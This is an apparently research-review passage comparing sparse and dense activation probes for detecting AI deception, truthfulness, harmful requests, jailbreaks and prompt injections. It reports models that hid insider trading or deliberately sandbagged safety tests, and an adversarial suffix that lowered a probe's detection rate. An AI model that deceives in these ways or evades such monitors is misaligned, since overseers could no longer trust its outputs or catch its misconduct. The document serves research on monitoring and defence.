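Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, compared SAE and dense probes in Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes the method and results. Each of Apollo's training pairs contains the same true fact, cut off before the end, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe reads only the words of the fact. Because the fact is identical in both versions, the probe can't use truth to tell them apart, but it could still learn to detect the earlier instruction instead of an intention to deceive.

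Apollo then tested the probes on models that hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The dense probe, an L2-regularised logistic regression, was best at telling deceptive responses from ordinary text unrelated to deception. This matters for false alarms, since most text that a monitor reads has nothing to do with deception. The types of probe, including those using SAE latents, performed about equally well at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

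*Among Us* (2025) had language models play a game in which some players must deceive the others. Dense probes detected the deception with AUROCs above 0.95, and two individual SAE latents also detected it well.

Choosing latents by their descriptions is less reliable. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game in which a model can win by lying about its team. Latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one, for secrecy, was reliably active. The samples were small, and the study had no dense probe for comparison.

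In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues looked for the latents that differed most between prompts where the model carried out an insider trade and prompts where it refused. The top latents had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions", which suggests that they track the subject of the text. The two sets of prompts also differ in whether the model made the trade, not in whether it lied, so a probe on these latents would be easy to read but would not detect lies.

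### Truth neurons

Two studies looked for truthfulness in individual neurons, and neither compared its neurons with a dense probe. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models two-choice questions from TruthfulQA and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron pushed the model towards the right answer. They kept between 35 and 655 neurons per model, including some units in the attention layers. Switching off 37 of them in Llama 3.1 8B cut accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

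Guessing between two options would give 50%, so losing information about truth can't by itself explain a score of 43.3%. The model may have started giving false answers more often than true ones, or it may have stopped answering in the required format. Li and colleagues report that switching off too many neurons caused the formatting failure, and they tuned the selection threshold by hand to avoid it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This looks more like general damage than the loss of a truth mechanism. The study doesn't test detection, because Li and colleagues didn't train a probe on the neurons.

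*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses neurons as detectors. Its method, TruthV, first uses 30 labelled questions to choose the best 0.1% of neurons, or about 460 in Llama 3.1 8B. It then runs the model on a question with each possible answer in turn, records which answer activates each chosen neuron most, and picks the answer recorded most often. In Llama 3.1 8B, TruthV averaged 70.1% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 60.4% for a similar method based on attention heads and 50.3% for picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. None of these methods trains a classifier, so the results don't show whether a dense probe would do better.

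TruthV detects correct answers, not lies, and it needs alternative answers to compare. For example, a neuron's activation might be 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one on one question, but 7 and 6 on another. Its vote for the answer with the higher activation would be correct both times, but no single threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues found this overlap even for their best neuron on a physical reasoning dataset. The best neurons were also not very legible, since the words their outputs promote had no visible connection with truth.

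### Truth and negation

A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" can fail on "Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

a = m + τg + τpq

where m is an average activation, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g represents truth in both kinds of statement, while q reverses when the statement contains a negation.

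Between true and false statements, the activation therefore changes by 2(g + q) if they are affirmative and by 2(g − q) if they are negated. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the direction g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, its scores for true and false negated statements differ by

2(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

If g and q have equal length, the probe can't separate true negations from false ones. If q is longer, the probe scores false negations above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g, which separates true from false statements of both kinds.

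Bürger and colleagues' classifier based on this structure was 93.8% accurate on 52 realistic scenarios in which a model might lie, compared with about 79% for ordinary logistic regression. But in Moustafa and colleagues' tests, Truth2D did no better than logistic regression on Gemma 2 27B. Accounting for negation removes one known source of error, and the lies in those tests probably differ from the training data in other ways.

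### Few dimensions or few neurons

A two-dimensional probe isn't necessarily a sparse one. Truth2D computes two numbers from the activation vector h,

z = Vᵀh

and then classifies z with two weights, u. In a model with 4,096 residual-stream dimensions, the matrix V has 8,192 entries, and all of them can be non-zero. The final score is u·z = (Vu)·h, which is an ordinary dense probe with the direction Vu. It can depend on every coordinate of the residual stream, and so on the output of every neuron in the earlier layers.

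A 2-sparse probe also reads a two-dimensional space, but its axes are two of the original coordinates, which a person can examine separately. Plotting statements in two dimensions with Truth2D shows how they separate, but not which neurons are responsible.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found in Llama 3.1 8B that limiting a probe to a few directions can improve its performance under distribution shift. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on some of Apollo's data. The directions were principal components, along which the training activations vary most, and each component can involve all 4,096 coordinates.

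They repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 components most improved the AUROC on labelled test examples, then scored the result on other examples from the same test set. The weights still came only from the role-playing data. The search kept about 15 components for hidden insider trading and 14 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

| Probe | Hidden insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
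| All dimensions, trained on role-playing | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model, trained on role-playing | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test labels, trained on role-playing | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Top 100 components, trained on the test distribution | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A small set of directions can therefore carry nearly all the useful signal, but the training data don't show which ones. When Yoo and Skapars ranked the components by their weights in a probe trained on role-playing, the top ones transferred no better than the full probe. This is a problem for sparse probes too, because their units are usually chosen from the training data alone.

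The second row of the table shows a way to choose components without test labels. A language model described each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, then rated how well the component would apply to other kinds of deception. The 19 components with the highest rating closed 78% of the gap to the test-guided choice for insider trading, but 25% for sandbagging. Readable descriptions helped even though none of the components was sparse in neurons. The evidence comes from one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether changing these components affects the model's behaviour.

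## Do sparse probes recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms?

A harmful request is in one way easier to detect than a lie, because the evidence is in the prompt and doesn't depend on what the model believes. But users can disguise a request with a jailbreak, and harmless prompts can contain alarming words. When Smith and colleagues tested sparse and dense probes on both problems, the dense probe was almost perfect and the sparse ones transferred worse. Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI got better results from SAE latents, but under conditions that differ in several ways.

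### A test on unseen jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues used four jailbreaks for training, three based on role play and one a string of characters found by automatic search. They kept two others for the shifted test and, where they had a choice, trained on the weaker ones. To create harmless prompts that look harmful, they took a dangerous request and asked only for a harmless operation on its text, such as counting the words. They used two such operations in training and two different ones in the shifted test.

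The shifted data also used different underlying prompts, which came from AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data. There were 1,014 validation prompts like those in training and 3,850 shifted prompts.

The dense probe on the residual stream had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. For larger probes, the team selected 2 to 50 latents, either by class-mean difference or with an L1 penalty, and the two methods gave similar results.

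In the post, about five latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe, while fitting the training set took about 20. Probes of that size did well on the validation data but distinctly worse on the shifted data, so someone who checked only the validation score would have missed the problem.

One possible cause was that the SAE lacked latents specific to chat, because its training text was formatted like user prompts but included none of the model's chat responses. Finetuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap between the sparse and dense probes. Training a new SAE entirely on chat data worked about as well, and adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

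Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which shows how much the SAE loses even with no limit on the number of latents. The table gives the drop in AUROC compared with a probe on the original activations.

| Data | Original SAE | SAE finetuned on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| Unseen, same distribution | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
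| Shifted | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On shifted data, the original SAE lowers the AUROC from about 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about one time in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The most natural explanation is that the SAE discards information that matters mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Alternatively, the information could survive in the reconstruction, but in a direction that didn't help the probe on its training data. Training a probe on reconstructions of the shifted prompts would distinguish these explanations.

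### Four explanations

Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on unseen prompts from the training distribution, so noise in the training set can't explain why they differ on unfamiliar forms. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal. Smith and colleagues suggest four possible reasons and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help. Even if it does, the SAE may not learn those concepts cleanly, or may lack some of the relevant directions. The SAE may also represent spurious patterns just as well as the true signal.

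Directions missing from the SAE best explain why probes do worse on its reconstructions, and the improvement from chat finetuning also suggests that the SAE is flawed. One version of the first explanation is that harmful intent is vague and depends on the labeller's values, but Smith and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the dense probe's success on other datasets. They had already used SAE latents to find and remove some spurious patterns from the data, which probably helped the dense probe too.

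Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment shows about SAEs. In Marks's view, it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. They might not, so sparse probes might transfer no better than dense ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts. Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use.

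One of the post's authors replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE didn't find the right concepts. The original objection is sound for the k-sparse results, since the first of the four explanations assumes a perfect SAE. It is weaker against the reconstruction result, where the number of latents isn't limited.

A reader in the same discussion as Marks pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's, matching its labels on, say, 98% of prompts. A dense probe could learn the benchmark's concept, while a sparse probe on a good latent could only use the model's. The sparse probe would then score lower despite being more faithful. The reader suggested using the probes to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. This would test faithfulness better than benchmark labels do, although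 predicting a refusal still wouldn't show that the model uses the probe's units.

### How reliable is the dense probe?

In other studies, dense probes did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last layer of seven models, and these were over 98% accurate on prompts from the training distribution. They also trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, then tested them on HarmBench and AdvBench. These probes recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts.

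The choice of datasets may explain much of this. The harmful training prompts were largely questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench, like Alpaca, consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would fail in this way. The figures are also accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they may understate how well the probes ranked the prompts.

To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the team also paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so phrasing strongly affected the probes' classifications. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such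 as a question about how to kill a Python process.

The harmless examples used to train these probes were ordinary instructions and questions, so the training did little to separate harmful requests from harmless prompts that contain dangerous text. Smith and colleagues included such harmless prompts, which may be why their dense probe did much better. False alarms remain a problem in newer work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that dense probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also didn't work on another.

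*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared probes on dense activations with probes on SAE latents, using 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model has to process). Each probe was trained on 17 datasets and scored on the one left out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe's AUROC was 0.912 on the unseen datasets, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. A probe on SAE latents scored 0.838 on the unseen datasets. It could put weight on all 131,072 latents, so the result doesn't show how limiting k would affect performance.

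The dense probe's advantage also varied across test sets and models. The SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 test sets. Its average accuracy was lower, at 74.5% against 81.8% for the dense probe, but about 70% of that gap came from one large dataset of prompt injections, on which it scored 26.1% against 63.1%. In Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe scored higher, at 76.2% against 68.3%. Fomin also reports an AUROC of 0.920 for dense activations in that model, so a badly placed threshold may explain much of the dense probe's low accuracy.

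Fomin then looked for latents whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset. For each latent j, the measure compares its weight w in the full probe with its weight when dataset i is left out, and keeps the lowest ratio:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ)

Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% in Llama and 44% in Gemma had a ratio of at most 0.5. This supports the idea that SAEs represent spurious patterns as readily as the true signal. Yet removing the 14 such latents in Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents made up for them. A probe could therefore still depend on the same patterns after every suspicious latent is removed.

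Dense probes have also continued to improve. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's prompt asking the model to classify the prompt, and reads the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUROC on nine unseen datasets by 3.8 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 points in Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.6 points in Qwen 3.5 9B, where the dense probe was already strong. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the instruction seems to make information about the prompt easier to read whatever the labels mean. The study didn't include an SAE probe, but any new claim for sparse probes should use a dense baseline of this kind.

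*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why both approaches could fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose superposition leads a model to store "weapon" and "cooking" in nearly opposite directions, because they rarely occur together. A linear probe trained on prompts with one or the other can detect weapons easily. But on a prompt about both, the two directions largely cancel, and the probe may get almost no signal. An SAE could in principle separate the concepts, but the SAEs in the study failed to recover them. Sparse coding did recover them; it searches for the best small set of latents for each input instead of applying a fixed encoder. A jailbreak is plausibly a new combination of this kind, though the dense probe's score of 0.999 suggests that cancellation was not a serious problem for the jailbreaks in DeepMind's test.

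### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

The most favourable result for SAE latents came from Anthropic's 2024 study *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes on middle-layer latents with an L1 penalty, and on raw activations from the same layer with an L2 penalty, to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test data included several other synthetic sets and one written by people.

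One test set consisted of synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. The latent probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this set and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the untranslated version. In one example, putting a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia into text-message shorthand changed the raw-activation probe's classification but not the latent probe's.

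Raw activations did slightly better on the prompts written by people. These prompts are probably closer to what a deployed monitor would process, although real users also translate and encode their requests. Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and still call raw activations a strong baseline.

They also trained decision trees, which are easier to follow than a weighted sum. A simplified tree used three latents, one for dangerous pathogens and two for technical steps in spreading them or keeping them alive. Even at a depth of five questions, the trees were less accurate than logistic regression, so the most readable version again performed somewhat worse.

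The latents may not isolate the concept, because a probe on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, did about as well as a probe on the latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty used to train the SAE makes latents weaker than they should be, which leaves traces of each one in the residual. When latents alone did worse than raw activations, adding the residual probe's predictions to the latents closed the gap. The SAE had therefore left out useful information, as in DeepMind's test.

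### OpenAI's comparison

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, April 2025) compared several kinds of probe on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Detecting harassment or violence is related to recognising harmful requests but is a different task, because a passage can contain either without asking for anything harmful.

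The SAE had about 512,000 latents, and the probes usually used the 1,000 whose means differed most between classes. With plenty of training data, ten latents were enough for competitive results on harassment. SAE probes generally beat a dense probe applied to the last token, except on sentiment, where most of the signal seems to be at the end of the review.

Tillman and Mossing recommend different methods depending on how much computing power is available. If there is enough to spare while the monitor runs, they recommend giving the model a description of the monitoring task and then probing its activations. This works well even with little labelled data, but the model has to process extra text. If that takes too much computing power but there is enough to train an SAE in advance, they recommend an SAE probe. They trained their own SAE on about 144 billion tokens. Running the probe takes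 fairly little computing power, because the version they used can compute the 1,000 chosen latents without computing the rest. If neither method is feasible, they suggest an ordinary dense probe.

They also tested two kinds of distribution shift, from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four comparisons, SAE probes did worse under the shift than dense probes that had performed equally well on the original distribution. This was clearest when the language changed, the kind of shift on which Anthropic's latents had done best.

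### What differed between the studies

| | Smith and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Tillman and Mossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Harmful intent | Bioweapons-related harm | Harassment and violence |
| Effect of pooling latents over tokens | Small gain | Large gain on synthetic prompts, loss on human ones | Large gain on most tasks |
| Extra SAE training | Chat data | Biology data | Chat data |
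| Result under shift | Dense better | Latents better on translated and encoded prompts | Dense better in two of four cases |

A probe can read one token, or it can take each unit's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which is called max-pooling. Max-pooling suits latents because they are usually zero. If a latent is active only on one dangerous phrase in a 500-token prompt, its maximum is its value on that phrase. A raw coordinate, by contrast, varies from token to token. If it behaves like standard normal noise, its maximum over 500 tokens will be about 3 whatever the prompt contains, and a phrase that raises it by 1 at a single token will rarely change that maximum.

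Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling helped latents and hurt raw activations, as this reasoning predicts. Bricken and colleagues, however, found that max-pooling helped both latents and activations on synthetic prompts but did worse than using the last token on human-written ones. They suspect it overfits, since it gives the probe about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. Max-pooling made little difference in DeepMind's test. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a dense probe that learns which tokens to attend to is a stronger baseline, but none of the three studies tested one.

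**SAE training data.** Anthropic trained its SAEs on extra biology text, which improved the results on every dataset except the human one. The SAE behind the score of 0.96 was trained on a mix of 90% biology data, so it probably had many more latents for the relevant distinctions than a general SAE would. This could explain why Anthropic's latents handled translation well and OpenAI's did not. However, DeepMind gained nothing from adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's finetuning data, which is evidence against a general rule that specialised data helps, although a few thousand prompts may be too few to change the dictionary. Specialising an SAE also makes it less suitable for other probes, and part of the appeal of SAEs is that one dictionary can serve many probes.

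DeepMind's dense probe scored 0.999 on shifted data, so no sparse probe could have beaten it meaningfully. Anthropic's raw-activation probe scored 0.90 on translated and encoded prompts, so latents had room to improve on it. A harder shifted test would have made DeepMind's comparison more informative, but its sparse probes still lost accuracy on the shifted data when the dense probe did not.

### The same request with different wrapping

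Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how elastic-net probes on SAE latents respond when the wording around a request changes but the request stays the same. They used 1,800 prompts, half of them harmful, and trained the probes only on the original versions. The probe for Gemma 3 4B had 415 non-zero weights out of about 65,000 latents, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B had 862 out of about 33,000.

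They then rewrote the test prompts in six ways. Four added irrelevant text, a competing task, an instruction about how to respond or a formatting wrapper, and the other two changed punctuation or swapped a few words. The AUROC on the original prompts was 0.941 for Gemma and 0.919 for Llama, and both stayed above 0.90 under all six rewrites, but 4.2% to 9.5% of decisions changed.

The probes were this stable even though the latents changed a lot. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs, Mei and Ma compared the latents active on the final token of the request before and after rewriting. When the rewriting added context or formatting, only 36% to 39% of the latents active in either version were active in both. The probes probably remained stable because they had hundreds of weights, so changes in some latents offset changes in others. A probe on five latents would probably be less stable,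 but Mei and Ma did not test smaller probes.

About 20 latents per prompt accounted for much of the change in the probe's score after rewriting. Mei and Ma reversed 72% of the probe's errors on rewritten prompts by restoring those latents to their original values in its input. This helps to explain the probe's individual mistakes, but it is not evidence about the model's behaviour, because the intervention changed only the probe's calculation.

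Two features of the test make the probes look more robust than they might be in practice. The researchers read the activations at the end of the original request, wherever it appeared in the rewritten prompt, but a real monitor wouldn't have that position. AUROC also doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probes missed. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 5%, the Gemma probe missed 23% of harmful prompts and the Llama probe missed 33%, even before any rewriting. The researchers didn't test a dense probe on the same prompts, so the results don't show whether the latents or the elastic net made the detector more robust.

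### Injected instructions and successful attacks

The number of units a probe needs can also depend on what it has to predict. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse probe to detect whether a text contains an injected instruction and another to predict whether the model will follow it. The distinction matters because models resist many attacks. With the baseline prompt template, one of six in the study, Qwen3-8B ignored the injected instruction in 322 of 500 attacks on a sentiment task.

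The probes' inputs are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each head, the probe reads how the attention of the last input token is divided between the developer's instructions and the data the model has to process:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

S_ins and S_data are the total attention on the instructions and on the data, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A value of ρ near 1 means the head attends mostly to the instructions. To compute ρ, a developer must know which tokens are instructions and which are data, and this is usually known.

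Both probes used an elastic net. The probe that detected an injected instruction in Qwen3-8B used about 10 attention heads per task and had an AUROC of 1.000. The probe that predicted whether the attack would succeed typically used 100 to 300 heads, and its AUROC averaged 0.953 over six models. In Mistral Nemo, on a summarisation task, detection used 7 heads, mostly in early layers, and predicting success used 149, mostly in middle and late layers.

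The exact head counts partly reflect the researchers' settings, since the penalty on the detection probe was 60 times as strong. But Qin and colleagues also varied the penalties on the sentiment task. Detection stayed perfect as the number of heads fell sharply, and failed only when no useful heads were left, while prediction of success got gradually worse. This is better evidence than the head counts alone that the signal predicting success is spread across heads.

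Qin and colleagues also argue that the two probes capture separate processes because their weights are nearly orthogonal. This is weaker evidence, since two small sets of heads chosen at random would rarely overlap much, so their weights would also be nearly orthogonal. The detection probe's score predicted a successful attack with an AUROC of only 0.707, which is more direct evidence.

Combining the probes reduces the number of prompts rejected for attacks that would have failed anyway. With the baseline template on the sentiment task, a system that rejected every detected injection would have rejected all 322 failed attacks. Rejecting a prompt only when both probes flagged it cut this to 12.4% of failed attacks, while 1.6% of all attacks succeeded and got through. When an attacker optimised a suffix against the second probe, that probe's detection rate for successful attacks fell from 94%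 to 73%, though the test used only 50 adversarial prompts.

For harmful requests, a probe could similarly need only a few units to detect dangerous subject matter but many more to tell whether the user wants help with it. The attention results don't test this, and they don't show that the selected heads cause the model to follow an injected instruction.

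## Does sparsity help across many tasks and kinds of distribution shift?

Most of the comparisons so far tested one concept or a few related ones, and a single concept can happen to suit one kind of probe. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks to compare sparse probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes. The sparse probes had no consistent advantage, even under the difficult conditions where the researchers had expected them to help.

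### Adding sparse probes to the toolbox

Some of the tasks are easy, such as recognising the programming language of a piece of code. Others are hard, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. The main model was Gemma 2 9B, read at layer 20. The sparse probes used the 16 or 128 latents with the largest class-mean difference. They competed against five methods on the raw activations:

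- logistic regression, the usual dense probe
- regression on the principal components of the activations
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

With so many methods, the one that scores best on the test data may owe its score to luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. They picked the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the choice. The benefit of having SAE probes is

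Δ = AUROC(choice from baselines and SAE probes) − AUROC(choice from baselines alone)

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The SAE probe is selected for its higher validation score, but its test score is lower, so Δ is −0.02. Selecting by validation score changed the study's conclusions. On some very noisy datasets, SAE probes had seemed to do better when the researchers compared the best test scores, but the researchers couldn't reliably tell from validation scores when to use them.

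The procedure has biases both for and against SAE probes. Adding several SAE probes gives more chances to pick one that did well in validation by luck, which could make SAEs look worse. But the best baseline also did better than the best SAE probe in a direct comparison. The researchers chose which SAEs and values of k to use partly based on test scores on the standard tasks, which slightly favours the SAE probes.

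A reader commenting on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* raised a better objection, that a model may represent a concept with a few features at one layer but not at another. Reading the wrong layer would hurt a sparse probe more, because a dense probe can still combine many weak signals. Layer 20 was also where the baselines did best. The person who replied agreed in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference.

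### Results with plenty of data

With enough balanced training data, the researchers expected SAE probes to perform worse than probes on the original activations, because an SAE's latents leave out part of the activation. Across the 46 tasks with individually listed scores, logistic regression on the last token averages an AUROC of 0.934. SAE probes on 128 latents average 0.919 with an SAE that has about 408 latents active at a time, and 0.908 with one that has about 68. Logistic regression already scores at least 0.99 on 21 of these tasks, so a sparse probe has almost no room to beat it. On the other 25, SAE probes trail by an average of about 0.025 with the SAE that has 408 active latents and 0.04 with the one that has 68.

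Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the number of latents, k, from 1 to 512. On almost every task, the AUROC kept rising with k, usually smoothly but occasionally with a jump. If the SAE had a small set of latents for each concept, the scores should have risen quickly and then levelled off. SAEs with more latents active at a time also made better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered.

### Scarce data, imbalance and noise

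The researchers designed the harder tests to favour sparsity. A dense probe with thousands of dimensions can easily fit accidental patterns in 20 training examples. They hoped that a sparse probe would avoid this, and that the benefit would outweigh the information lost in the SAE.

| Condition | Range tested |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples |
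| Label noise | up to 50% of labels flipped |
| Distribution shift | eight tasks, with 300 altered test examples each |

SAE probes brought no consistent gain under any of these conditions. With very little data, the procedure usually chose an SAE probe, but this was because several methods had perfect validation scores and ties went to SAEs. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B, which did not include distribution shift, gave the same overall result for plentiful data, scarce data, imbalance and noise.

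One likely reason for the failure with scarce data is that the researcher has to choose the latents using the same few labels. Suppose 100 latents are unrelated to the concept, and each is independently active on half of all texts. With three examples per class, about three of these latents will separate the classes perfectly by chance. Limiting how many latents the probe can use doesn't help the researcher pick the right ones.

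### Eight shifted tasks

The researchers created distribution shift in eight tasks. They translated the test texts for three tasks about the phrases "living room", "social security" and "control group". For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the names or used cartoon characters. The last two tasks used extreme versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. Validation data from the original distribution can't show which method will work best on the shifted data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. Logistic regression generally transferred better, as the dense probe did when Smith and colleagues tested harmful intent.

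The "living room" latent, whose AUROC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French, is the clearest example of how a sparse probe fails. GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 other languages, and the latent was more active on the English than on any of the translations. An AUROC of 0.64 is still better than chance. If the latent were simply on or off, that score would mean its activation rate was 28 percentage points higher on positive texts than on negative ones. No one could have detected this weakness from the English training data.

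Dense probes may have an advantage here because they can spread weight across several related features. For example, the model might have one feature for the English phrase and another for the idea of a living room in any language. If both predict the label equally well in the English data, an L1 penalty may keep only the phrase feature, while an L2 penalty gives weight to both. The phrase feature does not activate on French text, but the L2 probe can still use the other one. The study did not test this explanation, and another possible factor is that the SAE lacks a clean latent for the general idea.

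### Removing latents that look irrelevant

The sparse probes might have failed because they used latents that only happened to predict the label in the training data. To check this, the researchers took the top eight latents for each of three shifted tasks and had one language model describe them. They then told a second model, OpenAI's o1, the kind of shift and had it rank the descriptions by relevance. The table shows six of the eight latents for the living room task.

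| o1's rank | Description, shortened | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Locations, particularly indoor spaces | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 7 | Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

They then kept only the highest-ranked latents. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC under shift by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the entailment task. For the third task, recognising politicians, the main text reports an increase of 0.077. This is almost certainly an error and should be a decrease, because the same passage concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix reports that pruning failed on this task.

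Even the successful cases recovered only a small part of what the probes had lost. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the relevant latents themselves don't carry over to the new data, and that spurious latents are not the main problem. The living room latent supports their conclusion, but the test works only if the descriptions are informative. The latent for laboratory equipment came last in o1's ranking but had the highest AUROC in French. The rank correlation between o1's order and the French AUROC is 0.17 over all eight latents and 0.75 without that latent. They suspect that its description is poor or that the French test data has its own spurious pattern.

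Descriptions were unreliable on other tasks too. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone pruning latents by description would probably have removed it.

### Reading the whole text

All of these probes used only the last token. When the researchers max-pooled the SAE latents over the whole text, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. This gain may not reflect an advantage of SAEs, because only the SAE probes had access to the whole text.

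Max-pooling raw activations works poorly, so the researchers gave the baselines a different way to combine tokens. An attention-pooled probe computes

score = Σₜ αₜ (xₜ·v), where αₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and v is an ordinary set of dense weights. If one phrase reveals the answer, the probe can learn to put most of its weight on that phrase. When this baseline was included and validation scores were used to choose between last-token and pooled probes for both the SAE and the baseline, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

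These percentages come from few datasets. The paper describes a random sample of 60 but lists 46, and the three win rates match one, nine and four wins out of 46. The mean AUROC over the 46 is 0.924 for a probe on 128 max-pooled latents from the SAE with about 408 active latents, and 0.940 for the attention probe. Results vary a lot between tasks. The SAE column in the table below gives the highest score among the six SAE probes, which slightly favors the SAE probes.

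| Task | Dense, last token | Best SAE probe | Dense, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Neutral sentence pairs (neither entailment nor contradiction) | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |
| Physical reasoning | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |

Pooling latents helps most when the evidence can appear anywhere in the text, as with hate speech or emotion. SAE probes are behind on entailment and physical reasoning, where the answer depends on how parts of the text relate. A list of which latents were active somewhere in the text doesn't record those relations.

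Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may also explain Anthropic's favourable result with its bioweapons classifier, since that study max-pooled the raw activations too. Its dataset may instead have been one of the few on which SAE probes really perform better.

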